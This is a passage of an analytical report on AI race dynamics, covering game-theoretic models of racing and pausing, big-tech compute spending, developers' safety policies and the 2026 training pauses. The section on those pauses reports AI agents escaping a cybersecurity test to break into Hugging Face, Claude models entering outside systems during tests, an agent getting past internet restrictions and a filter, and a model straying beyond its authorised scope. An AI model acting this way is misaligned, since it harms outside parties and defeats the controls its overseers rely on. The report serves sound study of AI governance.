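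Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at 20% a year, its rival's lowers it at 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hazard be constant above the threshold. The outcomes for two firms that start level with safety are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
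| Above 10% | Pacing only |

If the hazard is below the lower limit of 5%, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Racing gives them both an extra half-year of progress every year, which is worth half the difference between 20% and 10%. A firm whose rival always races will slow to the pace of safety only if the hazard is above the upper limit of 10%, because slowing gives up half of 20%. Between the two limits, both firms are better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, which is the coordination game from the first section.

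Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed, the limits fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a hazard of 4% no longer rules out pacing. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience when the hazard grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the larger dangers later. Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the developers.

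Pacing is also hard on the leader, which has to slow down while its rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Even so, the leader races if it expects its rival to keep racing. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, pausing means a long and dangerous wait, so the leader keeps racing even when its rival is willing to pace.

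Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, which gives them time to cheat before rivals find out. When the hazard is between the two limits, firms can sustain pacing only if this lag is short enough. In the half-speed example, with profits discounted at 20%, pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 5% and works at any lag if it is above 10%. The longest workable lag is about 17 months at a hazard of 6% and more than five years at 8%. Placing an independent evaluator in each company could shorten the lag, because the evaluator could report on models before release.

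### Two models of states that reach opposite conclusions

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes two states close to deploying human-level AI. A system is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π, and each state loses D in a disaster. A winner that keeps the whole prize expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the loser expects −(1 − π)D. The shared disaster term cancels out, as in the previous section's example, so a state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π.

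Suppose I is $1 trillion, π is 80% and D is $20 trillion. A state would rather lead than follow if the system is worth more than $1.25 trillion, but the winner can expect to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the system is worth $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $1 trillion and the follower $4 trillion, so both states would rather lead. Doubling D raises the upper limit of the region to $11.25 trillion and does not change the lower one.

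Disagreement about safety makes this worse. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects deploying first to save it $2 trillion in disaster costs. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Both states may believe their own system is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

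Tan proposes changing the payoffs. With the original numbers, giving the runner-up at least 44% of the prize would stop states from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for both states combined. The same would happen if the leader had to post a deposit of twice D, the cost of global ruin, and would lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. He concedes that nobody could post that much, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

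Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, each state either pauses, which makes its own system completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each side.

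If the two states are equally capable and luck plays a small part, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A moratorium is easier to reach when losing is less bad: if the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

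A gap in capability can leave the leader willing to pause and the laggard unwilling. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. But if the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard races until C reaches about 3.6.

These two models differ mainly in what happens if a state holds back. Tan compares deploying with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system. He says he is modeling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He never compares deploying with neither side deploying. In the $5 trillion example, that outcome is worth zero to each state, which is better than the leader's loss of $1 trillion. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and the suicide region would become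 another coordination game.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the danger, so the size of the catastrophe affects whether the two sides race. But the model makes a moratorium look easier than it is, because it assumes that pausing removes all the risk and that one side still wins the full prize afterwards. A ban that left both sides without superintelligence would be worth less to each of them. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious harm, citing open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes, but this evidence doesn't measure how governments weigh that harm against winning.

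Tan's result applies to the last weeks of a race, when a state is convinced that its rival will deploy. The moratorium model applies to an earlier stage, when each side's choice can still affect the other's. States that want an agreement therefore have a reason to reach one before anyone is close to finishing.

### Knowing where rivals are and seeing that they have stopped

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival stop can lower it. The results are compatible because players get the information at different points in the game. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety levels only once, after learning who is ahead, so nobody can respond when a team cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to follow, and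 one that cheats can expect the race to resume.

In practice, the same inspection often provides both kinds of information. An inspector who confirms that a company has stopped training a model may also learn how good the model is. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while it shows that rivals are years from deployment, but to set off a sprint when it shows that one of them is close. An inspector could reduce that danger by reporting only whether a developer has kept to an agreed limit.

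### What the models leave out

More rivals make trust harder to establish, even when every developer can see whether the others have stopped. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to be rational, the chance that all of them are is 66%, and the danger remains if even one developer continues. Secret projects make trust harder still. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows who its rival is, and news of a stop is always true. In practice, a developer can't wait for confirmation that a project it doesn't know about has stopped, and a known rival might announce a halt while continuing somewhere else.

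In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone agrees on the hazard. Suppose developer A puts it at 5% and developer B at 1%, and each would gain 5% by advancing. A is ready to stop, but B isn't. Even if B is rational, it looks to A much like the crazy type that never stops, at least until the danger grows or B changes its mind. So a developer has to trust its rival's beliefs about AI risk as well as its rationality.

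In these models, a disaster destroys everyone's prize. If a firm instead expects its own business to survive half of all disasters, perhaps because they would strike a rival or another country, the 5% rule becomes a 10% rule and the firm races for longer.

Profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models grow smoothly, with no sudden jump when someone builds superhuman AI. For this forecast, that may be the models' biggest omission. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each month of building a system that would multiply its value by ten. Continuing for a month is then worth about 45% of its current value, so by the same rule it would stop only if the hazard reached 45% a month. A developer that believes it could gain a decisive advantage might therefore accept risks that would stop an ordinary business.

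## Spending data: what developers pay for compute

If companies expect superhuman AI to be worth trillions of dollars, contest theory implies that they should spend enough on compute for the spending to show in their accounts. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own a large part of the world's data centres, and as listed companies they publish their capital expenditure every quarter. The table shows this expenditure in billions of dollars per calendar year. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and those for 2026 are the companies' forecasts from October.

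| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **149** | **246** | **409** | **720–740** |

The total grew by about two-thirds in both 2024 and 2025, and the forecasts imply growth of 78% in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) reports $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

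The 2026 total equals about 2.3% of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), up from 0.5% in 2023. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips come from Asia. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter.

All the forecasts for 2027 are higher. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together. Bank of America expects large cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion (LaC News24, 2026). The rating agency S&P expects more than $1.3 trillion from a group that also includes Oracle and SpaceX (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). The research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to rise from $957 billion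 in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Compute is growing more slowly than spending because prices are rising. TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, mainly because servers cost more, components are scarce and some suppliers want advance payment, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). When Meta raised its spending forecast in the spring, Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to the cost of components, especially memory chips, as the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026). If prices rose by 10%, a company that spent 60% more would get only about 45% more equipment.

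### What Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed

Anthropic rents most of its compute under contracts with other companies. According to its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year and has promised to pay far more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total for the named deals, which run to 2036, at between $782 billion and $807 billion.

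Anthropic redacted its own total, and other estimates are lower. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier draft, of at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic would owe about 80% of that whether or not it used the chips. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the commitments made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more and says that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double this. The highest totals therefore include a large amount of spending that Anthropic is not obliged to make.

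Even so, the obligations are large for a company of Anthropic's size. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That would be about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion that Zvi Mowshowitz gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough on its own to cover roughly 15 months of these payments.

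Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion whether or not it uses the compute, and it can get out of either contract only if the supplier seriously breaks it. If Anthropic wanted to slow down, it could stop training new models and use the chips to serve customers, but it couldn't save the money by switching them off.

Anthropic also gives investors a commercial reason for speed. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. A developer that released nothing for a year could lose most of its sales to newer models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That warning is weaker evidence than the sales figure, because prospectuses list even remote risks to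 protect companies from lawsuits.

OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing only confidentially, so its plans are less clear. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect roughly $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI may have changed its plans since. The lower figure averages $120 billion a year over five years, close to the average for Anthropic's biggest deals.

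SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, raised $75 billion in its June share offering. Its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division up to $120.5 billion by 2029 to rent Nvidia chips, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX would be unlikely to rent that much compute to a rival if it thought the next few months would decide who rules the world. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so SpaceX could take the chips back.

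### China

TrendForce doesn't publish a separate total for its four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Analysts expect the five American companies on its list to spend about $799 billion in 2026, according to the half-year figures in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Subtracting that from TrendForce's overall total leaves roughly $160 billion for the Chinese companies, a fifth of the American amount. The two estimates may treat leases and delivery dates differently, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

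Capital expenditure also leaves out some of the compute that Chinese developers use. LaC News24 notes that American rules bar Nvidia from selling them its most advanced chips but don't stop them from using such chips remotely. When they rent chips in foreign data centres, the investment appears in another company's accounts. Nvidia has reportedly asked data-centre customers to sell at least 51% of their services outside China under future contracts, which suggests that Chinese demand for rented compute is substantial.

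Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders on much smaller budgets. The best open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites, and several of the strongest are Chinese. If copying remains this cheap, extra spending gives the leader only a short lead, which by the marginal rule isn't worth much unless the prize is enormous. A leader that kept its best systems to itself might pull further ahead, though.

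### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive included a forecast of what developers would pay for a single training run. She assumed about $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, with a ceiling of 1% of US output. The starting figure looks plausible, although developers rarely publish the cost of individual runs. The ceiling is untested. Some people treat it as already broken because the four big companies' combined capital expenditure passed 1% of US output in 2025, but that spending covers a year's worth of data centres, not one training run. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026, $8.9 billion, was less than 3% of her ceiling for one run.

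Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model assumed that investment would speed up once AI could do a noticeable share of people's cognitive work, because investors would "wake up" to its value. Growth has since risen from about 65% a year to 78%. The model predicted a change in this direction, but the increase is too small to confirm a model with dozens of assumptions, and higher prices account for part of it.

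Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest prediction that can already be checked. In 2024 he expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If 70% of the four big companies' capital expenditure is for AI, they alone will reach his 2026 figure, and current forecasts for 2027 are close to his. His main prediction was a single training cluster costing a trillion dollars or more by around 2030. He also expected total investment to reach $8 trillion that year, a quarter of today's US output. To reach that from $730 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow by 82% a year for four years, and TrendForce expects growth of 60% in 2027.

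GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, estimates how much the world should invest in AI if it knows what automation will be worth. With the default settings, the estimate was tens of trillions of dollars almost immediately. Companies have spent a small fraction of that. Epoch AI didn't present this as a literal prediction, and the basic model leaves out things real investors face, above all doubt about whether the returns will come. Still, the gap suggests that investors either don't believe AI will soon do most human work or can't find the money and chips to act on that belief.

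Ordinary market analysts have forecast spending less accurately than Aschenbrenner. According to Mint, their average forecast of 2027 spending by five large cloud companies has risen by 183% since their first forecast, compared with an average revision of 33% over the previous decade. Their forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. In February 2026, Dell'Oro Group's *AI Boom Drives Data Center Capex to $1.7 Trillion by 2030* (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on data centres would reach $1.7 trillion in 2030. By October, TrendForce expected nine companies to spend nearly that much in 2027, although its figure includes some spending on things other than data centres.

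Aschenbrenner's accuracy so far supports his view that companies would keep up the pace of investment. It supports his reasons much less, because he also argued that customers would pay for useful AI long before anyone built a superhuman system. If he were right about customers but wrong about superintelligence, spending so far would look the same.

### A race or a growing business

Some executives do argue that spending too little is the bigger danger. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk because a company could miss superintelligence. The following month, according to Transformer's *The markets aren't bracing for an AI crash*, he told investors that it made sense to build capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". His reasoning is very close to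 the forecast's.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar-sounding statement in July 2024, when he said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". But he added that Google could find other uses for any surplus data centres. This is an ordinary business argument about an asset that keeps its value, and it would hold even if nobody ever built superhuman AI. Amazon's Andy Jassy talks about a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and expects his cloud division to become a trillion-dollar business within ten years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's October results.

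Customers paid Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, 48% to $33.2 billion at Azure and 39% to $46 billion at Amazon Web Services. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, says demand still exceeds supply.

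Part of that revenue comes from the race itself. In Mint, Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, defends the spending by arguing that people pay Anthropic and OpenAI, which in turn pay the cloud companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI also buy compute to train new models, using money from investors as well as customers. Alphabet reports a backlog of $567.7 billion in signed contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google equal about a fifth of that. A cloud company can therefore have an excellent business case for building data centres even if its tenants are racing.

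The cloud companies also hold stakes in more than one contender. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic and sell its models, while Google also develops competing models. Amazon (2026) reports that its investments, mainly in Anthropic, added $53.4 billion to its pre-tax income in the second quarter of 2026. In a contest where only the winner gets the prize, owning part of a rival reduces how much Google or Amazon would lose by coming second.

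Meta fits the idea of a race best because, as of late 2025, it sold no computing power to other companies and so had no cloud customers to justify its data centres. But it also uses AI to run its social networks and advertising, and in October 2026 it told investors that its AI assistant, Muse, needed a great deal of compute to serve users.

### How developers divide their compute

The split between research and customers would help to show what the spending is for, and Anthropic is the only leading developer whose accounts allow a good estimate. Tom's Hardware worked it out from the prospectus:

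| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free users, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

In a sample week in July, 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The best public estimate for OpenAI is older and comes from Epoch AI, which put the company's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for serving users. Research and training therefore made up about 70% of the total, a share close to Anthropic's.

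Anthropic kept this much compute for itself while turning business away. It earned $16.3 billion from paying customers with compute that cost $2.4 billion, or $6.80 per dollar of compute. Additional customers would have paid less than the average, and some research chips may not suit customer work. But at anything close to that rate, Anthropic gave up several dollars of immediate revenue for each dollar of compute it put into research. Its managers must think the research is worth at least as much as the lost revenue.

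The split shows that developers put the next model ahead of current sales, but not whether they want that model to win an ordinary market or as a step towards superhuman AI. Their reasons could be purely commercial. When four-fifths of revenue comes from models less than six months old, developers need research to keep customers paying.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic and OpenAI's research compute could cost about a fifth of what the four big companies are investing in 2026. If Anthropic still uses two-thirds of its compute for research when its five biggest deals are fully running, that research will cost about $68 billion a year. OpenAI would spend about $80 billion if its compute spending averages $120 billion a year and it uses the same share for research. These figures leave out the research that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX do for themselves, which none of them publishes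 figures for. So a fifth is probably too low for frontier research as a whole, but a large part of the money still seems to be going into capacity for customers.

### When the money runs short

The big companies paid for the early part of the boom out of profits, but profits no longer cover the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and positive only at Microsoft. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past year at $62 billion, down 70% from the year before.

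Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to the company. In the twelve months to September 2026 it was minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, which left it $9.1 billion short, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In the same quarter it also paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and put $3.2 billion into inventory, while it was building up stock of its own AI chips to sell. Without those two items, it would have nearly broken even. Its cash flow should come under much more pressure in the fourth quarter, when it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its forecast for the year.

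Companies are borrowing and selling shares to cover the gap. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter and bought back none of its stock. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering a $95 billion share sale. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $163 billion more in 2027 than they bring in.

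Investors have become less patient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October, its worst trading day ever. Business Standard puts the four companies' combined loss that day at $900 billion, but that figure probably combines falls on different days, because Amazon published its results after the market closed and Microsoft's shares barely moved. Capital expenditure was only one cause. Google's search revenue grew by 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and the company admitted that searches in its AI mode earn less from advertising, as The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports.

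None of the four companies responded by cutting its plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meta's shares had already fallen 10% in October 2025 after it announced spending of $70 billion to $72 billion for that year, and it still went on to plan about twice as much for 2026. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares but can't overrule him. A rise in borrowing costs might restrain him more than a fall in the share price, because Meta now needs outside money.

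### Chips, power and the time it takes to build

Even companies with money can't get all the compute they want. Because of supply constraints, Alphabet has been supplementing its own data centres with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, S&P Global (2026) reports. Memory is so scarce that server prices have risen. To secure future supplies, Alphabet has committed to buy $924.4 billion worth of chips, servers, electricity and other goods, according to Rijo, and has guaranteed a further $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

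Electricity limits developers differently, because they can't bid for a grid connection that doesn't exist yet. IBTimes UK reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need. That may ease objections from other electricity customers, but it doesn't remove the need to build power lines and power stations.

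Because of these delays, developers who expect a short takeoff have to buy compute in advance, based on a guess about when human-level AI will arrive. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. If the takeoff lasts a year or less, most of the chips a developer could use will be ones ordered before anyone had a human-level system, either by the developer or by a company willing to rent to it.

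## Developers' conduct: safety work under competition

AI developers already compete for customers, staff and investors, so how they treat safety work now gives some idea of how they would treat it in a closer and more dangerous race. It is only a rough guide, because none of them has a human-level system yet.

### Measuring safety effort

Outsiders could judge a developer's safety effort by how long it tests each model, how many people work on safety, what share of compute those people get, and whether the company keeps or loosens its own safety rules. The large developers publish their rules but rarely publish figures for the other three measures.

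Anthropic gave 6% of its AI research compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026, one of the few figures available for compute. If all compute not used to serve users counted as research, safety would get about 4% of the company's total, slightly less than the 5% in Gan's model. One week can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

Promises about compute are also hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had broken up the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

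### Shorter tests and looser rules

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the best-known report of a cut in testing, said that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. It attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. OpenAI released o3, the model in question, five days after the article appeared. METR, one of the outside testers, said it had relatively little time with the model.

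Automated tests can do a lot in a few days, so less time doesn't always mean less testing. But some dangers take longer to find. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

According to Business Standard, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, because the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person directing every step.

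OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, also makes allowances for competition. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

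Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards that rate 3. If the other conditions are met, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4. Other developers with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the rival's system is very dangerous, because a second dangerous system then adds less to the total.

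Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

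The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, since it can be only as careful about safety as its lead allows. If Amodei is right that American leads often last only a few months, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition affects safety effort, because both companies' rules refer to their rivals. They show what the companies have allowed themselves to do, which may be more than they have done.

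### Staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in posts that drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

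Coxon gave up money to leave, which is a good reason to think he meant what he wrote. But people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of staff. Underinvestment also doesn't have to mean a cut, since a company could double its safety budget and still spend too little if the danger from its models grew faster.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also held back work several times in 2026, sometimes at a cost to themselves.

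| Announced or reported | Developer | What it held back | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some late-stage training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August | Its agents had attacked another company, and Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during evaluations |
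| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had got around its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of its next model's training, by at least six weeks | More time for safety and security, with no incident |

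In the July attack, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training and moved resources to safety. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems during tests.

News reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

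All of the August and September decisions followed incidents or worrying test results. The companies did not say that a regulator had ordered them. Legal risk may still have mattered, since a company can expect lawsuits if its software breaks into other people's computers. Concern about reputation is a less likely explanation for the August pauses, which came before Coxon's posts. It may have influenced OpenAI in September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described growing unease among the company's staff and the public.

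Most of these incidents also gave the developers selfish reasons to stop. A company can't safely train agents that escape from its tests, and customers won't want to buy agents that ignore instructions. The pauses show that developers will slow down when a danger is visible and threatens their own business, but they are weaker evidence about how developers treat danger that falls on everyone else.

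Anthropic's November decision is better evidence because no accident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as writing that the company was acting "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of fixes for a short delay, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were. It also suggests that a lot of security work had been left undone while the company was moving faster.

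### What the pauses cost

In November, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, three days after OpenAI announced the pause. It must have trained the model earlier, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's decision.

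OpenAI's August pause seems to have done limited commercial damage. Siddiqui reports that in September, demand for Astra strained OpenAI's compute so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Rivals could still have gained customers or researchers without anyone outside the companies noticing.

The September pause can't have delayed OpenAI for long either. By 26 November, Mowshowitz was writing about the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, two months after the pause and less than two months after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. He later judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

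A six-week delay could be expensive if the prize is as large as some people expect. With the contest strength that Gan assumes, if one of three equal developers finished six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%. If the prize were $10 trillion, that drop would cost the developer roughly $250 billion in expected value. Anthropic may expect a smaller prize, doubt that six weeks will decide who wins, or think the delay makes a disaster much less likely, but its decision doesn't show which of these is true.

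### Separating competition from other causes

Nobody can observe how the same developer would have behaved without rivals. With no competitors, it might still have shortened its tests because automation had improved or to please its investors. It might also have paused after the Hugging Face attack, perhaps for longer than it did.

The closest comparison comes from OpenAI's history. The company spent six months testing GPT-4 when it was well ahead, and reportedly gave some testers only days with o3 when several competitors were close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. But between those releases OpenAI also gained experience, automated more of its tests and began releasing models more often, and any of these changes could have shortened testing without a race.

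Companies announce their pauses, while cuts to safety work usually become known through leaks or former employees, so counting the known examples of each would be misleading. A developer willing to give up a few weeks of sales might also behave very differently if it thought those weeks would decide who built superhuman AI.

### Attempts to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei talked about a pause that every competitor would join. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to a coordinated pause with rivals.

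The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Now he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He wanted companies to admit independent evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of progress. He also wanted the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

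Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay. Their support doesn't show whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in either would call for a general slowdown. Those in a prisoner's dilemma would then race anyway.

Altman's promise to accept evaluators with "employee-like access" went further because it committed OpenAI to something outsiders could check. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

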